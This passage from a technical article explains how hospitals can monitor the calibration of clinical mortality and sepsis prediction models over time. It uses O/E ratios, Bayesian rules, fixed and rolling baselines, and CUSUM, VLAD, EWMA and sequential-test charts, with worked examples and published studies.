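If s is 0.5, the analyst adds four deaths to both the observed and expected totals. A year with 12 deaths and 6 expected then gives a ratio of 16/10 = 1.6 instead of 2.0, and a year with no deaths and 6 expected gives 4/10 = 0.4 instead of 0. After the year with 12 deaths, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.2 is 84%, up from 29% before the data were seen. After the year with no deaths, the probability that it is below 0.8 is 96%, up from 40%. The yearly three-sigma chart would flag neither year.

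The result depends heavily on the prior. If s is 0.2, the analyst adds 25 deaths to each total. The year with 12 deaths then gives a ratio of 1.19, and the probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.2 is a little under half. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* shows how to estimate the variation in the logarithm of the O/E ratio between hospitals, which could guide the choice of s. But differences between hospitals may not match how much one hospital's ratio changes after a fault, so it is safer to try more than one value of s before monitoring starts.

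A Bayesian rule also has a false alarm rate. With s at 0.5, flagging the model whenever the probability of a true ratio above 1.2 exceeds 80% means flagging it at 12 or more deaths in a year. If the model is right, that happens about once in 50 years. If the true risk doubles, the average wait for a flag is just under two years, compared with about three years for the yearly three-sigma chart, which flags at 14 deaths. The Bayesian rule flags the doubling sooner because its threshold is lower, which also produces more false alarms.

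## What happens when the patient population changes

In most of the calculations so far, the invented hospital has had the same mix of patients every month: 300 with a 1% risk of death, 80 with a 10% risk and 20 with a 45% risk. Real hospitals open wards, lose specialists and replace their software. Some of these changes leave a good model as accurate as before and others make it much less accurate, and the O/E ratio does not reliably show which has happened.

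### Four changes and what they do to the ratio

The case mix can change while the risk for each type of patient stays the same. The relationship between predictors and outcome can change, so the same test results correspond to a different risk. The outcome can become more or less common for everyone. Finally, staff or software can start recording the predictors or the outcome differently.

| Change | Expected deaths | Average deaths | O/E ratio |
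|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix: 40 high-risk and 280 low-risk patients | 28.8 | 28.8 | 1.00 |
| Relationship: a new treatment cuts the true risk of high-risk patients from 45% to 30% | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Overall level: every true risk rises by a quarter | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Recording: missing blood results make half the high-risk patients look like 10% patients | 16.5 | 20 | 1.21 |

A general rise in risk and a broken laboratory feed look almost the same on this chart, but the first requires updating the model's probabilities and the second requires repairing the feed. A chart of how many patients receive each score would distinguish them, because the missing laboratory results halve the number of patients with a score of 45%. A later section covers how doctors can also change the ratio by acting on the predictions.

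When only the case mix changes, the ratio stays at 1.00 as long as every predicted risk is right. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves this for prognosis, where a model typically predicts a future event from its causes, such as age. Discrimination does change. With 40 high-risk patients, the invented model's AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.88. If the 300 low-risk patients went elsewhere, the AUC for the remaining 100 would be only 0.70, though every prediction would be as accurate as before. An analyst who charted only the AUC would mistake this drop for a fault in the model.

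A diagnostic model typically infers a disease from its effects, such as fever, so a change in case mix means that more or fewer patients have the disease. The AUC stays the same, but the predicted probabilities become wrong. If the proportion of patients with an infection rises from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 45% has a true risk of 65%.

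Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, the AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so the evidence is weak. Many hospital models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors, and for these models neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to stay stable.

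Relationships between predictors and death change often, but this may harm predictions less than expected. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Of 48 patient characteristics, 22 became more or less strongly associated with death over time, but only six of these changes remained after the researchers adjusted for the unit and for the patients' other characteristics. A model fitted to the earlier years still ranked patients well in the last period, and its predictors had roughly the right weights, but it predicted too many deaths. This is encouraging for a hospital that tracks only the O/E ratio, which is sensitive to that kind of error.

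Mortality can also fall while patients become sicker. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe this pattern for EuroSCORE in 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the O/E ratio dropped from 0.73 to 0.37. If the ratio had stayed at 0.73, the sicker patients would have raised mortality to about 5.6%, twice the actual figure. The AUC did not steadily decline.

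Changes in how data are recorded can be very abrupt. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, gives hospitals a checklist of changes that can impair a model, many of which concern data. Its supplement cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the switch to a new edition of the diagnosis codes. One in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell in frequency by more than 20%. Earlier, new codes and payment groups for sepsis had raised recorded cases of severe sepsis 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while reported mortality among patients with sepsis fell. Presumably many of the added patients were less ill, so a model that treats a sepsis code as a sign of danger would start to overestimate their risk.

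Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration often drifted before discrimination did, and the decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patient population. This is some evidence that data problems do more harm than changes in patients, but four systems in one organisation are too few to settle the question.

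### Errors that cancel

The first section described a month in which errors in the low-risk and high-risk groups cancelled out. The same would happen every month, on average, if the true risks in the three groups were 2%, 10% and 30% instead of the predicted 1%, 10% and 45%. An average of 20 patients a month would still die, as predicted, so the monthly chart would produce only false alarms for years.

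Then a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department. High-risk patients double to 40 a month and low-risk patients fall to 280.

- Expected deaths: 280 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.45 = 28.8
- Average deaths: 280 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.30 = 25.6

The O/E ratio drops to 0.89, so the model now appears to overestimate risk, but its errors are the same as before. If the number of high-risk patients had instead fallen to 10 and the number of low-risk patients had risen to 310, the ratio would have been 1.10 and the model would have appeared to underestimate risk.

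This happens because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, which here are 2, 1 and 0.667. Each group's weight is its share of the expected deaths:

- Usual patients: 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.667 = 1.00
- After the closure: 0.097 × 2 + 0.278 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.667 = 0.89

Since the closure, a larger share of patients has come from the group whose risk the model overestimates. A typical month now has a z of only −0.7, and the hospital would have to pool about 18 months of data for a typical z to reach −3. By then staff would probably look for a recent fault in the model or credit the wards with better care.

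Calculating the ratio separately for each risk group would reveal the errors before the case mix changed. Over a year of usual patients, the low-risk group would have 72 deaths against 36 expected (z = 6.0), and the high-risk group would have 72 against 108 expected (z = −4.7). This is particularly easy with a classification tree, which sorts patients into groups called leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same risk. *Statistical process control for validating a classification tree model for predicting mortality* (2012) describes more than five years of monitoring one such model, including its performance in individual leaves.

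Lowering every predicted risk until the ratio returned to 1 would worsen the predictions for low-risk patients, which are already too low. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* includes a simulation in which the case mix, the event rate and the effect of a predictor all changed together. Correcting only the intercept left the calibration slope at about 0.75, while correcting both the intercept and the slope brought the calibration slope to between 0.95 and 1.00.

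### Two models for the same Dutch patients

A steady ratio of observed to predicted events can be a bad sign if the patients have changed. *Statistical process control for monitoring standardized mortality ratios* (Minne, Eslami and colleagues, 2012) compared two models that predict death among intensive care patients aged 80 or over: a logistic regression based on a standard severity score and a classification tree. The researchers divided 12,143 patients, admitted between January 2004 and July 2009, into 30 consecutive groups of about 405 each and plotted the SMR for each group.

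Their stability rule classed a model as unstable if two consecutive points were more than two standard deviations from the mean, or if any single point was more than four away. If the points are normally distributed, this rule raises a false alarm about once every 490 points, slightly less often than three-sigma limits do.

The regression model's AUC was stable throughout. Its SMR was stable for the first 23 groups, or roughly four years, but then four consecutive points fell more than two standard deviations below the mean, as did two later points. Patients' severity scores had gradually risen while their mortality showed no trend, so the model was predicting too many deaths. The control limits came from only 2,289 earlier patients, so chance could easily have shifted the centre line by 0.4 of a standard deviation. That might explain a few low points, but not a downward trend.

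The researchers then refitted the regression before each period, using all the data since 1997, and the SMR became stable again. In 2009, 15% of hospitals had an SMR above 1 under the original model, and 35% did under the recalibrated one. Both figures can be right, because the original model compares a hospital with care between 1997 and 2003, while the recalibrated one also includes more recent care.

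The tree's SMR was stable without recalibration and was 1.00 over the whole period, compared with 0.94 for the regression. But the tree ranked patients less well, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.79. Minne and colleagues conclude that its SMR responds too little to changes in the population. The SMR may have stayed stable because two errors cancelled out: the tree did not fully account for patients becoming sicker, and better care prevented the extra deaths that it had failed to predict.

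### Fixed and rolling baselines

Refitting the Dutch regression made its SMR more stable because it updated the baseline to match the newer results. Any hospital that monitors a model for several years has to decide whether to update its baseline too.

Suppose the invented hospital's true O/E ratio starts at 1.00 and rises by 0.01 every month. A rolling baseline, the average of the previous 12 months, rises with it. Each month's ratio is on average only 0.065 above that baseline, a third of a sigma, so the rise would look normal on the chart however long it continued. With a baseline fixed at 1.00, the gap would reach 1.2 sigma after two years and three sigma after about five.

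EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell even more slowly, by about 0.036 a year. If the decline was steady, each month's ratio would have been only about 0.02 below a rolling 12-month baseline. Over the same period, the model went from overstating the average risk by 37% to overstating it by 171%.

A fixed baseline, by contrast, keeps flagging every lasting change, even a welcome one that everybody understands. If a new treatment halved every patient's risk, the hospital would have about 10 deaths a month against 20 expected. The chart would flag the roughly three months in ten with 8 or fewer deaths, year after year. Staff would soon ignore it and might then miss a new problem.

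Monitoring teams should keep the baseline fixed until someone has explained the change, then reset it and record the date and reason. Resetting it automatically would, in effect, make it a rolling baseline. A CUSUM chart may also need new limits after a lasting change in case mix.

Some analysts take the baseline from the unit's own first year. In simulations of three intensive care units with about 50 admissions a month, Koetsier et al. (*A Comparison of Internal Versus External Risk-Adjustment*) refitted a standard mortality model to the first 12 months of data. Refitting removes an existing mismatch between the model and the unit, but it also hides any problem already present in that year.

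A hospital can use both a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed baseline to detect slow drift. The fixed comparison works much better with whole years than with single months. In the example of the steadily rising ratio, the third-year average is 0.24, or three standard errors, above the first-year average, so the drift is clear after three years instead of five.

### Winter

If winter only brings in more frail patients, and the model takes frailty into account, expected and observed deaths rise together, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths need not change. The ratio rises if influenza makes patients with the same recorded features more likely to die.

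A short baseline can make seasonal variation look like drift. If the ratio of observed to predicted events is normally 8% above average in winter and 8% below it in summer, a hospital that sets its baseline in summer will find its winter results 17% worse. A rolling three-month baseline would show an apparent deterioration every winter and an improvement every spring. Twelve months is the shortest baseline that avoids this, because it includes every season once.

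A small hospital can't estimate a separate seasonal correction factor for each month from its own data. With 20 expected deaths a month, it would need about 15 years of data to measure the ratio of observed to expected deaths in January with a standard error of 0.05. Estimating a single factor for a four-month winter would take about four years, while a factor from regional data would be available immediately.

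Adding the month to the model itself may not be enough. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, included the month of surgery in a model that predicts pneumonia after an operation. Its accuracy still varied with the seasons, although the seasonal pattern in its calibration was weaker. A model can also rely too heavily on seasonal patterns. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of Google Flu Trends, which tracked influenza in the United States and missed the H1N1 pandemic because it relied so much on ordinary seasonal trends.

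### The pandemic in Michigan and Germany

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. It had admitted its first patient with Covid-19 three to four weeks earlier. According to the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had become a common sign of a viral disease that the hospital's sepsis procedures were not designed for.

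Alerts also rose outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of Covid-19. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The proportion of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Cancelled operations explain part of the increase, because they removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the absent patients would have caused an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the smaller patient total. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, a change in what fever and other signs meant, or both. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, so their figures are evidence of a heavier burden on staff but do not establish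 that the model became less accurate.

Switching off the alerts still seems reasonable, because the hospital could not wait for outcomes and even a correct alert helps little if it prompts the wrong procedure. A monthly O/E chart would have been too slow, but a daily count of alerts would have shown the surge within days.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports on models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained each model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, up to 2021. No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge suddenly, even during the pandemic.

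Calibration was less stable, shifting for delirium and sepsis in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how the outcomes were identified. Delirium and sepsis were identified from discharge diagnosis codes, which depend on coding habits, and kidney injury from laboratory criteria, which are less likely to change. The researchers also tried reducing the size of the kidney injury dataset and making the condition rarer in it. Calibration remained stable, so a small number of cases probably does not explain the difference. If they are right, part of the apparent drift came from changes in how diagnoses were recorded rather than changes in the patients or the models.

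The proportion of patients at Nürtingen with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the proportion with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. The study describes the increase in alerts as slight, which understates it. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations. The AUCs, all near or above 0.90, also call for some caution because the researchers tested the predictions at the end of each stay, when the record could include information from after the illness began.

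### Groups within the population

An overall ratio of observed to expected deaths can hide a group of patients for whom the model predicts poorly, just as it can hide errors at different levels of risk. Suppose 40 of the invented hospital's 400 monthly patients speak little of the local language, so staff record their symptoms less fully. They have the usual mix of predicted risks but die one and a half times as often as predicted. Over a year, this group has 36 deaths against 24 expected, a z of 2.8. The whole hospital has 252 deaths against 240 expected, a z of 0.9.

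Recalibrating to the hospital total would hardly help this group. Raising every predicted risk by 5% would bring the overall ratio of observed to predicted events back to 1.00, but the group's ratio would still be 1.43, and the predictions for everyone else would become slightly too high.

Davis and colleagues looked for such gaps in American veterans' hospitals. Using operations from 2013, they trained models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter on about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

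The updates kept overall calibration stable, but their effect on the gaps between groups was unpredictable. Accuracy here is the proportion of patients the model puts on the correct side of a fixed risk threshold.

| Model | Gap in accuracy between women and men, original model | The same gap with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Death | Widened | Widened less |
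| Pneumonia | Widened | Little different from the original model |

Despite these gaps, the models were initially 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women, largely because fewer women had complications and the models wrongly put fewer of them above the threshold. But among patients who developed pneumonia, the proportion the model identified was about 18 percentage points lower for women than for men. A hospital therefore has to decide which error matters most before it chooses a measure of fairness.

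A calibration gap between two groups can also narrow because the model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration deteriorated for men and stayed the same for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped men more than women and restored it. Undoing the update would have made the groups more equal only by making predictions worse for men.

The gap in calibration between racial groups was mostly stable, but the pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained. A hospital that looked only at the overall results would have seen the improvement and missed the gap.

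Women had only 9% of the operations, so an update fitted to all patients mostly reflects men. The figures for women were imprecise even in this national dataset. In the first test of the mortality model, the O/E ratio was 0.34 lower for women than for men (95% confidence interval 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher). A single hospital would usually have to pool several years of data, or combine its data with other hospitals' data, to measure a gap of that size.

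## Charts that add up evidence over time

The three-sigma rule uses only one month's data at a time, so the invented hospital waits 16 months on average for a flag when every patient's risk is a quarter higher than predicted. By then, about 80 more patients have died than the model predicted.

Feng and colleagues suggest ordinary control charts, also called Shewhart charts, for isolated errors, and a CUSUM or an EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart for lasting shifts in an average. CUSUM and EWMA charts combine evidence over time, but the analyst has to know the normal average and variance and choose a size of shift to look for. In their simulated example, the relationship between patients' measurements and their later blood pressure changed at the 30th patient, and a CUSUM crossed its limit at the 35th. They did not run a Shewhart chart on the same data, so the example doesn't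 show how much time a CUSUM saves over one.

### Expected minus observed deaths

The simplest chart of a running total is the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which comes from heart surgery. For each patient, the analyst adds the predicted risk of death to the total and subtracts 1 if the patient dies. If a patient with a 10% risk survives, the line rises by 0.10, and if the patient dies, it falls by 0.90.

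The height of the line is the number of predicted deaths minus the number of observed deaths since the chart began, and its slope is how fast that difference is currently changing. During a level stretch, the model predicts the right total number of deaths. If the invented hospital's line falls by five a month, five more patients are dying each month than the model predicts. If the line climbs steadily, the model predicts too many deaths. The slope matters more than the height, because results from three years ago can keep the line far above zero.

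The VLAD has no simple control limits because chance variation accumulates in the line. The standard deviation of the invented hospital's line is 3.9 deaths after one month, 13.5 after a year and 27 after four years, so three-sigma limits widen from about ±12 to ±81. If the hospital began having five extra deaths a month on the day the chart started, the line would reach the lower limit in five or six months. If the same increase began after four years, with the line at zero, it would take 19 months. If the line had drifted up to +30, which could easily happen by chance, it would take 26 months. Steiner and Woodall call this problem building up credit.

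In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998) applied their method, known as the CRAM chart, to 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London. They predicted deaths with the Parsonnet score, an American measure of surgical risk. After each operation, they compared the most recent patients with all the earlier ones. The recent group went back far enough to include 16 expected deaths, a number they chose because it gives a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of mortality.

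After 1,338 operations, mortality was 39% below the Parsonnet prediction. For the next 313 patients, the Parsonnet score predicted 26.4 deaths, which the researchers scaled down to 16 to match the hospital's earlier record. 27 patients died, and the chart crossed its 99% limit. Against the original prediction, the O/E ratio for those 313 patients was 1.02. Without the adjustment, the model would have looked most accurate just as the hospital's results were getting worse.

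The chart crossed its limit once more, around operation 2,189. Poloniecki and colleagues admit that their limits have no formal false alarm rate, because they tested again after every operation. A comparison of whole calendar years found no significant change in risk-adjusted mortality (P = 0.18). The series contains about 17 separate stretches of 16 deaths, so one or two crossings by chance would not be surprising.

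### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

Steiner, Cook and colleagues solved both problems in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) by changing the score and preventing the sum from falling below a set minimum. Their chart repeatedly compares the hypothesis that the predicted risks are right with the hypothesis that every patient's true odds of death are some multiple, often two, of the predicted odds.

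If the odds double, a predicted risk of p becomes 2p/(1 − p + 2p). A death is then 2/(1 − p + 2p) times as probable as the model implies, and a survival is 1/(1 − p + 2p) times as probable. The patient's score is the natural logarithm of whichever applies:

- after a death, log(2/(1 − p + 2p))
- after a survival, log(1/(1 − p + 2p))

| Predicted risk | Risk if the odds double | Score after a death | Score after a survival |
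|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 45% | 62% | 0.32 | −0.37 |

An unexpected outcome moves the sum more than an expected one. Among patients with a 1% predicted risk of death, it takes about 69 survivals to offset one death, but at a 45% risk, one survival more than offsets a death.

The analyst starts at zero and adds each patient's score in turn. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, so a good year can't offset poor results that come later. Here are eight patients from the invented hospital.

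| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | survived | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | survived | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 45% | died | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1% | survived | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 10% | died | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 45% | survived | −0.37 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 1% | died | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 1% | survived | −0.01 | 1.21 |

Since e^1.21 is about 3.4, the outcomes from patient 3 onwards are about 3.4 times as probable if the odds have doubled as if the model is right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sum restarts at the point that makes the evidence for a change look strongest. Stretches like this are common even under a perfect model, so the limit has to be much higher. When the sum crosses the limit, the last time it was at zero is a useful estimate of when the change began.

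A separate chart with a multiple of one half tests for a fall in the odds. This chart may be optional when monitoring surgeons, but it is the one that detects when a prediction model overestimates risk. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) adapts the CUSUM to calibration, which the next section covers. A later section covers versions that allow for treatment prompted by the model.

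Steiner and colleagues tested their scores on 6,994 operations at a British heart surgery centre. They compared a CUSUM using these scores with one using expected-minus-observed scores, after setting both to the same average run length when nothing had changed. When the odds of death doubled, the CUSUM using their scores took an average of 215 patients to signal, while the other took 485.

The same data show why the scores need to include each patient's risk. A CUSUM without risk adjustment flagged the trainee surgeons as unusually good in early 1995 and one experienced surgeon as unusually bad in late 1994. The trainees had operated on easier cases, and both flags disappeared when the scores included patient risk.

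Steiner and Woodall compared the CUSUM with a VLAD that had widening limits. In one scenario, patients had a 10% risk of death, but patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, every simulated CUSUM was over its limit, compared with 32% of the VLADs. The six deaths alone added 3.59 to the CUSUM, enough to put it over its limit of 3.4.

When mortality was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%, 8% of the variable life-adjusted displays (VLADs) were outside their limits after 25 patients, compared with 1% of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts. By 200 patients, the CUSUMs had overtaken them, with 32% outside their limits compared with 21% of the VLADs. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing staff the VLAD, which is easier to read, and running a CUSUM in the background to trigger alerts. This seems right for a prediction model too, because ward staff can make sense of "40 more deaths than predicted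 since March" but not of a CUSUM value of 6.3.

### Setting the limit by simulation

No short formula gives the exact limit, because the average run length depends on the whole mix of patients' risks. Steiner and colleagues calculated it numerically, but simulation is easier to follow:

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, from the hospital's recent records.
2. Let each one die with exactly the predicted probability, so that the model is right by construction.
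3. Run the CUSUM until it crosses a trial limit, and note how many patients that took.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the results.
5. Raise or lower the limit until the average matches the false alarm rate the hospital has chosen.

Running the simulation again with raised odds then gives the expected delay.

Suppose the invented hospital looks for a 50% rise in the odds of death, which would increase monthly deaths from 20 to about 27. By a standard approximation, a limit of 6 gives a false alarm about every 29 years. This is close to the rate for the upper three-sigma limit alone, so the comparison is fair. The waits below exclude the time needed for outcomes to become complete.

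| Change | Three-sigma chart, average wait | CUSUM, average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 32 years | 29 years |
| Every risk rises by a quarter | 16 months | 6 months |
| Every patient's odds rise by half | 7 months | 3½ months |
| Someone halves the predictions by mistake | 1½ months | just under 2 months |

The CUSUM saves the most time in finding modest, lasting errors, which monthly charts are worst at detecting. The three-sigma chart detects large errors just as quickly, so a hospital loses little by using both charts, provided it counts the false alarms from both.

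Detection time also depends on the size of shift the CUSUM is designed to detect. A CUSUM aimed at a doubling of the odds, with the same false alarm rate, would take about ten months to flag the rise of a quarter. The sum tends to fall because 25 deaths a month fit the model's predictions better than doubled odds, so it crosses the limit only after a chance run of extra deaths. It is better to aim at the smallest error that would change a doctor's decisions.

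### Eight alarms in Denmark

*Use of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to monitor 30-day mortality in Danish hospitals* (Rasmussen, Ulrichsen and Nørgaard, 2018) describes charts for all of Denmark's public hospitals, grouped into 24 units. The charts covered 77 diagnoses that accounted for about 80% of deaths within 30 days of admission. In 2015 they included 441,352 of nearly 1.1 million admissions.

The researchers fitted a mortality model to the 2014 admissions and designed the charts to detect a 50% rise in the odds of death. For each unit, they simulated 500 years of admissions 1,000 times and tested every limit from 3.0 to 9.0 in steps of 0.1. They chose the limit that gave a false alarm every 25 years. They ran each chart on the 2014 data first and carried its final value into January 2015, so that a unit already doing badly did not start from zero.

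The charts raised eight alarms in 2015. With 24 units and one false alarm per unit every 25 years, chance alone would produce about one a year, so most of the eight probably reflected something other than chance. The cause may have been worse care, but deaths would also exceed the predictions if a hospital changed how it coded diagnoses or if the model left out some ordinary variation. The researchers also did not reset a chart after an alarm, so a single period of high deaths could have caused more than one alarm.

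Rasmussen and colleagues followed up one alarm in detail. A unit's chart crossed its limit in late February 2015, and they compared the weeks when the sum rose fastest, 10 February to 7 March, with the four weeks before.

| Period | Observed mortality | Expected mortality | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 7 February | 8.11% | 6.74% | 1.20 |
| 10 February to 7 March | 9.64% | 7.36% | 1.31 |

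The model accounted for patients being sicker in the later weeks, but deaths still exceeded its predictions. The excess was concentrated among patients with pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease) and broken hips, and it was already present in the comparison period. The sum soon fell below the limit again. In 2016, separate quality measures showed that the unit's patients with lung disease or broken hips had died more often during 2015 than such patients elsewhere, and staff began reviewing medical records.

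This is good evidence that an alarm can point to a real problem before other systems do, but it is one selected case. Hospitals did not have to report what they found after an alarm, so nobody can say how many of the other seven alarms led to the discovery of a real problem.

Detection was slower in practice than in the simulations. A typical unit should detect the rise in 50 days on average, including the 30 days needed to know whether each patient survived. But the data arrived about three months late, and the researchers did not analyse the February alarm until June.

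They also refitted the mortality model and restarted the charts every January. This suits a system for detecting sudden changes in care, but it would hide slow drift in a prediction model's performance, as any rolling baseline does.

### Weighted averages and sequential tests

An EWMA chart gives recent results the most weight without discarding older ones. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest month, each new point is

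0.2 × this month's O/E ratio + 0.8 × the previous point.

If the invented hospital's average is 1.00 and the next month has 26 deaths, a ratio of 1.30, the new point is 1.06. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the three-sigma limits settle at 0.81 and 1.19 instead of 0.42 and 1.58. If the ratio were then exactly 1.25 every month, starting from an average of 1.00, the average would cross the upper limit in the seventh month. A practical advantage of the EWMA over the CUSUM is that its points are still O/E ratios, so staff can read the size of the error from the chart.

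Koetsier and colleagues used a risk-adjusted EWMA in their simulations to compare APACHE IV, a widely used mortality model, with a local version refitted to each unit's first year of data. The true odds of death were half those APACHE IV predicted in one unit, equal to them in another and double in the third. Nothing changed for five years in some runs, while in others the odds rose by half after the first year.

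| True odds compared with APACHE IV | Rise flagged by month 24, local model | Rise flagged by month 24, original model | Flag despite no change, local model | Flag despite no change, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 0% | about a third | 100% |
| Equal | 62% | 68% | about a third | 11% |
| Double | 68% | 100% | about a third | 100% |

The researchers conclude that units should use a local model, and they are clearly right when the aim is to detect change in a unit far from the average. In the unit where the odds of death were half those predicted, the original model's chart signalled a fall in mortality in 97% of runs even though mortality had risen.

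In the average unit, however, the original model did better on both counts, probably because the baseline was short, at about 600 patients. That would also explain why a third of the unchanged units had a flag within five years. A hospital whose O/E ratio is already near 1 would do better to leave the predictions unchanged.

In the other two units, the original model's flags are false alarms about care, but they correctly indicate a problem with the model, because APACHE IV's predicted odds were wrong by a factor of two from the first day.

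The sequential probability ratio test adds up the same scores as the CUSUM but lets the total fall below zero. The analyst stops when the total reaches an upper limit, concluding that the odds have risen, or a lower limit, concluding that they have not. If the analyst accepts a 1% chance of each mistake, the limits are about 4.6 and −4.6.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the test retrospectively to heart surgery and to the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. The test suits monitoring that ends in a decision, such as whether a model works well enough after a silent trial. When monitoring continues indefinitely, the test has the same weakness as the VLAD, because a long period of good performance takes the sum far below zero and the sum must rise again before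 the test can signal a later fault.

These charts can all track events other than deaths. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUMs and sequential tests for hospitals that use one AI system to judge the output of another, such as notes written by an automated scribe. The analyst would track how often clinicians disagree with the AI judge on audited cases.

### A fixed limit and a changing mix of patients

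Risk adjustment keeps the CUSUM from drifting upwards when sicker patients arrive, but it does not keep the false alarm rate constant. A patient with a 45% risk moves the sum by at least 0.32 whether or not the event occurs, while most patients with a 1% risk move it by 0.01. With more high-risk patients, the sum varies more by chance and reaches a fixed limit sooner, even if every prediction is right.

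The effect on the invented hospital's chart, aimed at a 50% rise in the odds with its limit fixed at 6, is as follows.

| 400 patients a month | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a 50% rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1% | about 100 years | 12 months |
| Usual mix | 29 years | 3½ months |
| 40 high-risk and 280 low-risk patients | 23 years | 3 months |

If the hospital used the same limit on a low-risk unit of the same size, the chart would be needlessly slow to signal. Lowering the limit to about 4.8 would return the false alarm rate to one in 29 years and cut the wait for a signal to nine months. For the sicker patients, the limit would have to rise to about 6.2.

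In some of Wittenberg's heart surgery scenarios, a change in patient mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms. He found that higher average risk leads to fewer false alarms, but this does not hold for the invented hospital, so checking the local mix is safer than relying on a general rule. Roy and colleagues also advise setting the limit again whenever the population changes.

*Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015), a thesis based on joint work with Woodall, removes the need to guess the future mix of patients by calculating a new limit for each one. The computer simulates thousands of series with the same sequence of predicted risks as the real one, using the model to generate the outcomes. When a patient with a predicted risk of 10% arrives, it adds a patient with that risk to each simulated series that has not already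 had a false alarm. The new limit is the value that a fixed small proportion of these series exceed. The chance of a false alarm at each patient therefore stays the same, whatever the mix of patients.

In the thesis's simulations, the false alarm rate stayed near its target without any assumption about the distribution of risks. Errors in the estimated risks still affected this rate, though less than with a constant limit. The correction accounts only for chance variation around correct predictions. If the model is wrong for high-risk patients and more of them arrive, the sum will still climb, as it should.

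The calculation takes a lot of computing when false alarms are meant to be very rare. At the invented hospital, one false alarm in 29 years is one in about 139,000 patients, so the computer would need to simulate some 1.4 million series for even ten to cross the limit at each patient. Checking the sum only at the end of each month would require far fewer series. The chance of a false alarm at each check would then be about 1 in 350, which 50,000 series can estimate well, and alarms would be delayed by at most a few weeks.

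## Tracking calibration over time

The charts in the previous section can accumulate evidence over years, but they all depend on the total number of deaths, so they rarely detect errors that cancel out between risk groups. Calibration tracking compares predicted and observed risk across the whole range of predictions and repeats the comparison as new outcomes arrive.

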